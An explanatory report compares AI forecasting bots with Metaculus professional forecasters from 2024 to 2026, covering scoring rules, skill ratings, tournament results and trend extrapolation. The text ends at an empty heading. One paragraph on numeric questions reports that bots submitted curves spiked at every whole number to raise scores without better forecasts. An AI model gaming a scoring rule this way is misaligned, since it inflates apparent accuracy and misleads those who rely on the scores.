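# AI Forecasting Bots and Top Human Forecasters on Metaculus: The Record and Whether the Trend Can Be Extrapolated

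## Who is compared with whom, and how forecasts are scored

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events such as elections, company results, wars and the weather. Since 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, programs that use one or more language models to research a question and submit a probability without human help. It has matched the best bots against paid human forecasters chosen for their strong records. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes from the results that the best bots are now equal to the top humans or slightly below them, and that because the bots gain about 0.9 points a month, they should be well past the best human forecasters within a year or so.

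The words "points" and "best" are ambiguous in that argument. A point is a unit of accuracy on a particular set of questions, and "the best humans" might be one professional, the pooled forecasts of ten professionals, or a different group of people.

### What a forecasting question looks like

A usable forecasting question has one answer that anybody can check later. To ensure this, it needs resolution criteria that define what counts as a Yes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists, among the typical questions in the spring 2026 tournament, one on whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing (form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15, 2026. OpenAI did later submit an S-1 confidentially, but its notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), is dated June 8, almost three months after the deadline. If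 the same notice had come out in early March, the answer would have depended on whether a confidential draft counts as a filing. The criteria have to specify this before anyone forecasts. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site's administrators make the final ruling. Some questions never get a clear ruling, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 in that tournament.

A question also has a closing date, usually well before the answer is known, after which nobody can change a forecast. In spring 2026 the bots had 90 minutes for each question and the human professionals had three days. The questions were about events that resolved between January and May.

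The OpenAI question is binary, so a forecast is a single probability of Yes. Binary questions made up 56% of the total. Another 13% were multiple choice. One of these asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and forecasters divided 100% among four options (the answer was second or third). The remaining 31% were numeric, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. For these, the forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible values. An older question of the same type, Metaculus' *How many vehicle deliveries will Tesla report for Q3 2025?* (2025), had a range from 400,000 to 600,000 and allowed for results beyond either end. The score depends on the curve's height at the true value, which for the first quarter of 2026 was 358,023, according to Tesla (2026).

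### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list as squared error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a binary question it is 0 at best and otherwise negative, and higher scores are better. All Metaculus scores derive from the log score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains.

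| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, forecast of 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log score, forecast of 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Log score, forecast of 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 |

If one forecaster says 80% and another says 60%, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't. The 80% forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the real chance is above 70%. With the log score, the break-even point is almost 71%.

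Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Metaculus gives an example of a sensible-looking rule that isn't proper, in which your score is the probability you gave to the correct answer. If you are asked whether a fair die will land on six, you should say 17%, but under this rule you would average 0.72 for saying 17% and 0.80 for saying 5%. Under the log score, 17% does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for 5%.

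For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Setting q above or below p makes the expected score worse.

The other term, p(1 − p), is the difficulty of the question. ("True chance" here means the best probability anyone could reach on the evidence available at the time.) A perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on coin flips, while someone who says 80% for events that are really 95% likely averages 0.07 despite making a sizeable error every time. You therefore can't interpret a raw score or a hit rate without knowing how hard the questions were. As Astral Codex Ten points out, being right 100% of the time about whether the sun will rise is not impressive. The solution is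 to have everyone answer the same questions and compare their scores, which is how Metaculus builds its peer and head-to-head scores.

The two rules differ sharply on forecasts near 0% or 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if you are right, but worsens it by 2.3 if you are wrong. The same mistake worsens the Brier score by only 0.018. This difference can change who ranks first, a general risk that *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of the scoringrules software package, warns about. Suppose 39 of 40 events happen. A forecaster who said 99.9% every time gets a better Brier score than one who said 90% every time (0.025 against 0.030), but a worse log score (−0.174 against −0.160). Metaculus ranks by log scores, while ForecastBench, the other main benchmark in this field, uses Brier scores, so the two could in principle rank the same forecasters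 differently.

Luck is a bigger problem than the choice of scoring rule. In the earlier example of forecasts of 60% and 80%, if 80% is exactly right, the worse forecaster still scores better on one question in five. It takes about 74 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead in log score reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling skill from chance. Two good forecasters would probably differ by much less than 20 percentage points on every question, so telling them apart would take more questions. The humans and bots in the spring 2026 comparison shared 99 scored questions.

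### What "superforecaster level" can mean

The lowest human yardstick is the median member of the public, and a bot can beat that without being very good. The Community Prediction is a higher one. It is the median of all Metaculus users' forecasts on a question, with more weight on recent ones. These users forecast for fun, and there may not be many of them. For example, the 2026 question *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* stood at 68% when 54 people had forecast on it, and Metaculus counted 157 by the time it had resolved Yes. The Community Prediction is still hard to beat, and has ranked in the top ten of the site's own leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

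Metaculus picks its Pros for their track record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. A single Pro is a weaker opponent than the team of ten, whose joint forecast is the median of the members' forecasts on a binary question and the average of their curves on a numeric one. During the tournament the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, while the bots could see none of this, so an individual Pro's score probably reflects some of what the others knew.

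Superforecasters, strictly speaking, are a different group from the top forecasters on Metaculus. The term comes from a competition to predict geopolitical events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat several other research teams to win it. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts. After the first year, it named roughly the top 2% superforecasters and put them into small teams, where they kept outperforming the other volunteers instead of falling back towards the average. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularized the term in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, and a successor company, Good Judgment Inc., now owns the trademark.

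Hatch, the company's chief executive, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* to calling Metaculus Pros Superforecasters. He writes that the company considers only candidates who have forecast at least 100 questions on its own platform, and that the accuracy comes from pooling the forecasts of a diverse, trained group. He has a commercial interest in the distinction, but the two groups are different people, and different organisations selected them in different ways. An AI system that draws with one group would not necessarily draw with the other. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of a group of Superforecasters as its human reference point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the organisers last collected such forecasts in 2024.

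The last benchmark is a market price. On a prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Beating the market can mean giving better probabilities than the price across a fixed list of questions, or making money. These differ because a trader can bet only on the few contracts that look mispriced. A program can also search hundreds of markets a week for such contracts, which no person has time to do. Astral Codex Ten offers this as one reason bots might earn large profits without forecasting better than the top humans.

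The same result can look strong or weak depending on which humans a bot is compared with. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of the site's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 human entrants in an open Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, which puts it in the top 3%. The bot also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

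### Why the median of a group beats most of its members

The median of a group's forecasts can score better over a set of questions than any member of the group, even if some member beats it on every question. For example, three forecasters might predict three events, all of which happen. On each event one says 90%, one 70% and one 50%, and they take turns so that each gives every number once. Each forecaster's average Brier score is 0.117 (lower is better), while the median is 70% every time and scores 0.09.

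This works because forecasters do not share all their errors. One person has missed a news story and another has a pet theory, and these mistakes tend to cancel because they point in different directions. The median is also unaffected by how extreme the most extreme guess is. Shared errors do not cancel, so if all three had misread the resolution criteria in the same way, the median would have reflected the same mistake. Adding people helps only as long as they bring in something new and are not much worse than the rest.

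So a bot can match an individual Pro and still be less accurate than the Pro team. In spring 2026, two bots scored slightly higher than the lowest-ranked of the ten Pros, but the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, where zero means equal accuracy. Bots also do better when pooled. Teams of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2, though Metaculus cautions that the differences among these small teams are mostly noise. Beyond ten, adding weaker bots began to make the median forecast less accurate, and a team of all 173 was clearly worse.

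### Models, bots and teams of bots

"AI" in these comparisons also covers a mixed group. Metaculus's house bots, at the simple end, exist to compare language models with one another. Each bot gives its model the same prompt of about 30 lines and the results of a news or web search, collects five forecasts and submits a combination of them. People often call this the bare model, which is roughly accurate, although the setup includes search results and combines several forecasts.

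Outside developers write more elaborate code around the model, called a scaffold, to organise searches, repeated forecasts, checks and averaging. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament. Its maker says it ran several research services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would decide the question and combined the results of multiple runs. Developers may also switch to a newer model mid-season, whereas the house bots stay unchanged.

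Metaculus's main comparison is between the ten Pros and a team of ten bots. To choose the team, Metaculus ranks all the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten. It then pools their forecasts by the same method as the Pros'. Because the selection uses separate questions, a bot cannot get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used in the comparison.

The argument that bots will soon be far ahead combines evidence from both ends of this range. The 0.9 points a month comes from Metaculus' chart of models running on the simple prompt. The closest results against top humans come from scaffolded bots, and the closest of all come from pooling the forecasts of small teams of these bots. Scaffolds and pooling could improve faster or slower than the underlying models, so the monthly rate for models on the simple prompt may not hold for scaffolded bots or teams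 of them.

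## What a point on the Metaculus scales means

Metaculus reports accuracy in several kinds of points, all based on subtracting one forecaster's log score from another's and multiplying by 100. The scores differ in whom the forecaster is compared with and when the forecasts are scored. The 0.9 points a month cited in the argument about bots overtaking humans is a change in the "skill score", a rating of language models that Metaculus estimates from many such comparisons.

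### Peer, spot peer and head-to-head scores

The peer score measures a forecaster against everyone else who answered the same question. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the N other forecasters gave to it. Metaculus defines

peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ) = 100 × ln(p / G)

where G is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities (multiply the N numbers together and take the N-th root).

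Suppose that three people forecast a binary question:

| | Forecast | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | +63.4 | −97.3 |
| Ben | 60% | +20.3 | +6.7 |
| Chloe | 30% | −83.7 | +90.6 |

If the answer is Yes, Ana's log score is −0.22, which is 0.29 better than Ben's and 0.98 better than Chloe's. Those two leads average 0.634, so she gets 63.4 points. Each column adds up to zero because one forecaster's gain over another is the other's loss. Ben scores above zero whether the answer is Yes or No, because he is never badly wrong and one of the other two always is.

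Metaculus ordinarily averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. The period before someone's first forecast counts as zero, so if Ana had forecast only for the second half of that time, she would get about half of her 63.4 points. A spot peer score instead uses only the forecast that stands at one set moment, which in the bot tournaments is the question's closing time. This suits a contest in which the Pros have much longer to answer than the bots, because nobody gains by answering early.

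The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with only two participants. For a question that resolves Yes, it is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

One of the bots' biggest wins, according to Metaculus, came on a question about whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18% for August 2024. The Pros' forecast was 6% and the bots' was 62%, and the rate did turn out to be above 18%. The formula gives the bots about 234 points for that question. If the rate had been 18% or lower, they would have lost about 91.

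A forecast on a numeric question is a probability curve, and its log score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. Metaculus scales the height so that a flat curve across the question's whole range has a height of 1. A forecaster who puts all the probability in a tenth of the range therefore has a height of about 10 there. Metaculus adds 0.01 to every curve so that no score can be minus infinity, and it caps the height at about 35.

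Metaculus also appears to halve peer scores on numeric questions. It gives the largest possible peer score as 691 on a binary question and 408 on a numeric one. The formula yields 691 for the most extreme binary forecasts the site accepts, 99.9% against 0.1%. For curve heights of 35 and 0.01 on a numeric question, it should yield 816, twice the stated limit. The formula for the site's Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a know-nothing guess, explicitly divides by two for numeric questions, a number Metaculus chose to give numeric and binary questions similar average scores. If peer scores are halved the same way, a forecaster who concentrates the curve in the correct tenth of the range beats a flat curve by about 115 points, and one who concentrates it in the wrong tenth loses to the flat curve by 230.

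Bots have been able to exploit numeric scoring when the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. A bot can submit a curve with a spike at every integer and nothing in between, which raises its score even if it has no better idea of the answer. People who draw their curves on a screen can't easily do this. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a "discrete" question, where forecasts are scored on the probability they give each whole number.

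### From points to probabilities

Dividing an average head-to-head score by 100 and undoing the logarithm gives the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03 against the Pros. Since e^(−0.2003) is 0.82, the bots on average assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, or about 1.2% less. These differences are relative, so 18% less than 70% is about 57%.

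| Gap in points | What it refers to | Less probability on what happened | If the stronger side said 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One month of the trend | 0.9% | 69.4% |
| 1.25 | Bot team behind Pro team, spring 2026 | 1.2% | 69.1% |
| 4.51 | Best single bot behind Pro team, spring 2026 | 4.4% | 66.9% |
| 16.5 | Best listed model behind Pros, June 2026 leaderboard | 15% | 59.4% |
| 20.03 | Bot team behind Pro team, second quarter of 2025 | 18% | 57.3% |

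On a binary question, a forecast of complete certainty in the right answer scores 69 points more than a forecast of 50%. A gap of 16.5 points is almost a quarter of that maximum gain.

The conversion from points to percentages is exact for binary and multiple-choice questions. On numeric questions, a point stands for about 2% of the curve's height if Metaculus halves the head-to-head score, as it seems to halve the peer score. The percentages in the table are approximate because both teams' results mix all three types. Baseline points are a different unit. Moving from 50% to 80% on a question that resolves Yes is worth 68 Baseline points, but 47 head-to-head points against someone who stayed at 50%.

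The averages are also geometric, which gives a lot of weight to a few questions where the forecasts are far apart. In early 2025, the Pros and the bots forecast whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of one of the site's own tournaments. The Pros knew that Metaculus's bots were ranked 277th and 299th, and gave a 0.7% chance. The forecasting bots failed to find the rankings and gave 81%, partly out of optimism about AI progress. A Metaculus bot did finish in the top 100, so the forecasting bots gained about 475 points on that question under the head-to-head formula. In a season of 100 questions, that would move the average by almost five points, as much as five months of the trend.

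### How Metaculus rates the models

The tournaments run a few times a year, and their entrants keep changing. To compare language models continuously, Metaculus runs its own bots on most of the site's open questions and rates them on a model leaderboard. The bots use a fixed prompt and usually the same news search (AskNews), so a difference between two ratings should come from the models.

No two models answer exactly the same questions, since they come out at different times. Metaculus therefore compares each pair of models on the questions they share, then combines these head-to-head scores into one skill score per model. Its methodology page does not explain how it combines them, but the general idea is that if model A beats OpenAI's GPT-4o by 10 points on the questions they share, and a later model B beats A by 5, then B should rate about 15 points above GPT-4o, even if B and GPT-4o share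 no questions. With many overlapping pairs, the ratings are the numbers that best fit all the results.

These comparisons measure only the gaps between models, so Metaculus had to choose a zero point. It chose GPT-4o, which had made more forecasts than any other house bot as of February 2025. A model's forecasts count only for a year after its first one, because models tend to get worse at forecasting as their training data goes out of date. GPT-4o was already competing in the third quarter of 2024. If the one-year rule applies to it too, the newest models are compared with it only indirectly, through other models, and small errors in those comparisons can add up.

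The leaderboard stood as follows on June 17, 2026, according to Metaculus. "High" means the bot ran the model with a high setting for how much it reasons before answering.

| Forecaster | Developer | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Pros | | 36.0 |
| Community Prediction | | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 High | Anthropic | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 High | OpenAI | 16.1 |
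| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High | Anthropic | 14.9 |
| o3 High | OpenAI | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 High | OpenAI | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0 (by definition) |

Every model in the table except GPT-4o came out in 2025. Metaculus (2026) adds a model only once it has enough forecasts for a comparison, and can score it only after the questions resolve. By mid-June, the table still lacked Gemini 3.1, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the state of the art in May 2026, and GPT-5.4, which nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey were using. The model with the best score, 19.5, was already about seven months old, and the best models available at the time were probably better.

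### How the scale differs from Elo

Astral Codex Ten gives the trend as 0.9 "Metaculus Elo points" per month. Its follow-up essay, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, describes the scale as "an Elo-like construct" with GPT-4 at zero, though the leaderboard puts the later GPT-4o there. A point on this scale means something different from an Elo point, although the comparison is natural because both systems turn pairwise contests into one number per player.

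Elo is the rating system of competitive chess. The gap D between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. AI researchers use the same method to rank chatbots. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, calls it a clean solution for contests in which a judge picks the better of two answers.

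If the leaderboard's points were Elo points, the 16.5-point gap between the Pros and Claude Opus 4.5 would mean that the Pros win 52% of the time, and a month's progress would be too small to notice in thousands of games.

Elo also ignores the margin of victory, while the Metaculus scale measures only the margin. Metaculus reports that the Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions in spring 2026. If each question had been a game of chess, that would be a clear lead of about 100 Elo points. But the Pros led by only 1.25 points in log score, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The win rate measures how often a team is closer to the truth, and the log score measures how much probability it gives to the truth on average.

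Steadily rising Elo ratings in chess are a poor guide to how far Metaculus skill scores can rise, because the two scales behave differently at the top. A chess player who wins every game narrowly can keep raising their Elo rating as long as there is someone to beat, but a forecaster who is always slightly better than the Pros stays only slightly ahead on the Metaculus scale. The possible lead on each question is also limited. If the Pros gave 80% to what happened, even a forecaster who knew the answer could beat them by only 22 points.

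### What else moves the scores

A bot's peer score depends on the other forecasters' predictions as well as its own. If Chloe had said 75% in the example above and the answer was Yes, Ana's score would drop from +63.4 to +17.6 and Ben's from +20.3 to −25.5, although their own forecasts were unchanged. The gap between them would still be 43 points. The gap between two forecasters' peer scores on a question equals their head-to-head score times n/(n − 1), where n is the number of forecasters. With 173 bots, that factor is practically 1, so gaps between bots on the same questions in one tournament are comparable with head-to-head scores.

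*Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes Metaculus' own GPT-4o bot as a stable control whose score against the other bots got steadily worse from season to season as the others improved. It ranked 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. The bot wasn't a perfect control. Metaculus notes that OpenAI changed the model slightly over that time, and that the bot's prompt and news source changed too.

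For the same reason, scores earned against different opponents don't belong on one chart. The Community Prediction averages 14.8 peer points against Metaculus users, and the winning bot of spring 2026 averaged 18.9 against other bots, so these averages don't show whether the bot is better than the Community Prediction.

The skill score avoids most of this by holding GPT-4o at zero, but the human lines on the chart can lag behind changes in human performance. Metaculus calculates them from all questions that both humans and bots have forecast since the first model's first forecast, and warns that they may move as new questions come in. The Pro line is thus an average over about two years. If it rested on five seasons of equal size, and the Pros did 10 points better than usual in the latest one, the line would rise by only 2. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus suggested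 that the Pro team had improved with practice, and Pros it asked said that learning to work together had helped more than AI tools had. A model that reaches the line will therefore have matched the Pros' average over the period, which may be lower than their current level. It is also unclear from the methodology page whether the line shows the score of a typical Pro or of the team's pooled forecast, which is harder to beat.

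The mix of question types also changes between seasons. In 2024 the Pros and bots competed only on binary questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −14.8 on the binary questions and −20.0 on the full set, so comparing the full set with the 2024 results would make the bots look about five points worse because of the new question types. Later shifts in the mix have mattered less. If the question types in the second quarter of 2025 had been in the same proportions as in spring 2026, the bots would have averaged −18.7 instead of −20.0, which explains very little of the improvement between the two seasons.

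A run of easy questions can make two sides look closer on peer scores without either having changed. If one forecaster leads another by an average of 10 points over 50 questions, and the organisers add 50 more on which both say 99% and are right, the lead falls to 5. Metaculus calls peer scores "relatively immune" to question difficulty, which is right in that a hard set of questions lowers everyone's results together.

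Sampling noise is large compared with a monthly gain of 0.9 points. GPT-5.1 High came first among the house bots in the spring tournament, averaging 11.3 points over 295 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 15.5. That is about four points either way, or more than four months of progress. It beat standard GPT-5.1 by 6.8 points in that tournament but by only 2.3 on the June leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored slightly higher without the extra reasoning than with it.

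Finally, the fixed prompt probably understates what a model can do. Using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fair, though Metaculus acknowledges that the prompt may suit some models better than others. Metaculus found that the five best scaffolded bots in the autumn 2025 tournament beat house bots without scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question, an advantage it equates to about nine months of progress in the models. The advantage may be growing, because the best house bot on the simple prompt fell from 2nd in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026, although the field also grew from 96 bots to 173. If it is growing, a trend line fitted to the house bots' scores is too low for the best bots and rises too slowly.

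## Bot teams against professional forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has published six comparisons between a team of its best bots and a team of ten Pros, and the Pros scored higher in all six. Up to mid-2025, they led by 9 to 20 points. They led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Either of those 2026 leads could easily be due to chance.

### How the comparison works

Each season, Metaculus gives the bots several hundred questions and gives the Pros about a hundred of the same ones. In recent seasons it has mostly chosen the Pros' questions at random from the bots' upcoming ones, but Metaculus says that in late 2024 it picked slightly harder and more uncertain questions for the Pros. The Pro tournament is private, so the bots can't copy the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the Pros had three days to forecast and the bots had the last 90 minutes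 of that period, so both could use the same news.

Metaculus picks the bot team by total score on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so that a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used to compare the two groups. In spring 2026, a bot's average score over the 99 questions shared with the Pros had a standard error of about 4 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the ten luckiest would have looked about 8 points better than they were, and choosing them for the team would have inflated its score against the Pros. The effect would be somewhat smaller in practice, since many bots run on the same models and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

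The rule kept four of the ten bots that scored highest on the 99 Pro questions off the spring bot team, because they had done less well on the other questions. The four bots that took their places all ranked lower on the Pro questions.

The bots still have some advantage, because Metaculus picks them after the season ends, using their results on questions about the same few months, whereas it picks the Pros on their past record. In January 2026, nobody could have known which ten bots to pool. The questions used to pick the bots can also be related to the ones used to compare them with the Pros, so a lucky guess about oil prices, for example, might help a bot on both. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions when it ranks the bots, although in spring the same ten would have qualified without the weights.

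In 2024 Metaculus used a more complicated rule that also chose the team's size, based on how well teams of one to ten bots would have done on the bot-only questions. This rule selected nine bots for the third quarter but only one for the fourth, pgodzinai, which the software engineer Phil Godzin had built in 15 to 40 hours. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, switched to the simpler rule before they knew the results.

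### The six results

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pro team. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Score | 95% interval | Shared questions | Question types | Bots in team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – | Binary | 9 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 (weighted) | Binary | 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | 10 |
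| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | – | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | 10 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The interval beside it is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two teams were equally accurate. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The spring report's p-value of 0.247 is much lower partly because it is one-sided, counting only leads for the Pros. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.

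Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025 and surveyed 39 of the developers afterwards, but it seems not to have compared the bots with the Pros that season. Its spring report lists four earlier comparisons, the last of them in the second quarter of 2025. So the results can't show whether the bots caught up gradually over the following months or mostly at the end.

The first four seasons show no trend. The scores appear to get worse from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the intervals are about 20 points wide and overlap heavily. Metaculus notes that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout. The differences among the four scores are also not statistically significant on a standard test (p-value of about 0.3).

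The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is much too large a change to be sampling error. The standard error of the change is about 4.7, so the rise is four standard errors. If the bots' true level had stayed the same, a change that large would occur about once in ten thousand tries. The result doesn't depend on comparing spring 2026 with the second quarter of 2025, the bots' worst season, because the spring score is also more than four standard errors better than the average of all four earlier seasons, which is −14.5.

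Besides sampling error, changes Metaculus made to the conditions could have moved the score. It gave the Pros three days per question instead of two, and the bots 90 minutes instead of two hours, which should have helped the Pros, if anyone. The field also grew from 96 bots to 173, and the prize pool from $30,000 to $50,000, which gave Metaculus more good bots to choose from.

The spring questions may also have left less room for disagreement. The standard deviation of the gap between the two teams across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Either easier questions or bots whose forecasts had become more like the Pros' could explain this. The questions were still hard enough to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Individual Pros averaged about 23 points above the field in spring, and a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse against the Pros than the top ten did. This suggests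 that the best bots did improve.

### What the Pros did better in 2024

Metaculus examined the match in which the bot pgodzinai lost to the Pros by 8.9 points. If every event had a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who always said 50% would beat one who randomly said 30% or 70% by the same margin.

The bot and the Pros were both well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they called 70% likely happened, for example. The Pros were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 26 points for the bot. The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2%, compared with 7% for the bot, and the highest fifth averaged 87%, compared with 76%.

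The bot's largest loss came on a question about whether Miami's lowest temperature in December 2024 would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The bot gave this a 12% chance and the Pros gave it 86%. The answer was Yes, and the bot lost 197 points. Another question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros knew that Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The bot gave it 3% because it mistakenly put the company's value at $1.2 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite its mistake. With 96 questions, a few results like these can change the average by several points.

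### Results by question type

Metaculus had just added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first half of 2025, and the bots did very badly at multiple choice, so their lower scores in that period don't mean that they had become worse forecasters. The table shows the bot team's score on each question type, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Season | Binary | Numeric | Multiple choice |
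|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | none | none |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 (96) | none | none |
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −8.7 (20) | −37.5 (24) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 (63) | +3.5 (21) | −5.0 (9) |

The spring numeric score covers the questions with a continuous range of answers and leaves out six others that Metaculus counts as numeric.

Only the binary questions can be compared like for like across all five seasons. The bots stayed between 9 and 15 points behind the professionals on these questions until mid-2025 and were 2.5 points behind in spring 2026. That is an improvement of about 12 points since the second quarter of 2025, compared with almost 19 on the full set. If binary scores varied about as much as full-set scores did, the improvement is about two standard errors. It is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears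 from the headline scores.

More than half of the overall gain came from numeric and multiple-choice questions, although these made up about a third of the spring set. Some of the gain may have come from fixing technical faults. Three of the ten bots in the team for the second quarter of 2025 were Metaculus's own house bots, whose prompt that season, according to Metaculus, omitted the lower and upper limits of numeric questions. Metaculus later improved how the prompt handles those limits, and the spring 2026 team contained no house bots. Also in the second quarter of 2025, many bots shared a piece of code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions. Fixing such errors raises a bot's score without improving its judgment about the world, though it still makes the forecasts more useful to anyone relying on them.

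The bots' 3.5-point lead on numeric questions in spring is their only lead so far on any question type, and it is based on 21 questions. Metaculus did not calculate a confidence interval for it because the scores were too far from a normal distribution for the usual method. The multiple-choice result is even weaker evidence because it comes from only nine questions.

### The Pros won more questions

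The Pros scored higher than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, or about 63 of the 99. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The Pros' lead in questions won was therefore statistically significant, even though their lead in points was not.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the Pros were more accurate. For example, if events have a true chance of 80%, Pros who forecast 85% are slightly too confident and bots that forecast 75% are slightly too cautious. The Pros win by 12.5 points when an event happens and lose by 51 when it doesn't. They win four questions out of five, but over many questions the two teams' average scores are almost equal.

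Many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins, which fits this pattern, and in late 2024 the Pros made more extreme forecasts than the top bot. If that was still true in 2026, it would explain how the Pros won nearly two thirds of the questions but led by only a point. The 64% suggests that the Pros are usually closer, but the average score matters more to someone who has to bet or plan on the probabilities, because it reflects how bad the rare misses are.

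### Individual Pros and bots

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots together as individuals, by total score on the shared questions. Pros took all of the top ten places in both the first and second quarters of 2025, with a house bot in 11th each time. In spring 2026 they took the top nine places. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, came 10th and 11th, ahead of the last Pro in 12th. Wilson reports that in the summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

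GreeneiBot2, the best bot in the spring ranking, averaged 20.5 points, about 2 fewer than the Pros' average of 22.6. The ten Pros' individual averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, all within GreeneiBot2's 95% interval of 14.4 to 26.5.

Ranking by totals also penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, which would have put it fifth in a ranking by averages, above six of the Pros. But it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Metaculus prefers totals because a high average over fewer questions is more likely to be luck. This bot's interval is wide, from 11 to 35. Missed questions also matter to a user who needs an answer to every question.

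The Pros' fall from nine of the top ten places to six in a few months may partly reflect the growth in the number of bots, from 173 to 274 over the same period. There are always ten Pros, so each additional bot raises the chance that a lucky one reaches the top ten. Wilson and Bash warned about this in their analysis of early 2025. When they looked only at that season's 48 binary questions, a house bot rose to 6th place. The team comparison is more reliable because Metaculus chooses the team members without looking at their scores on the questions that count.

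### Adding more bots to the team

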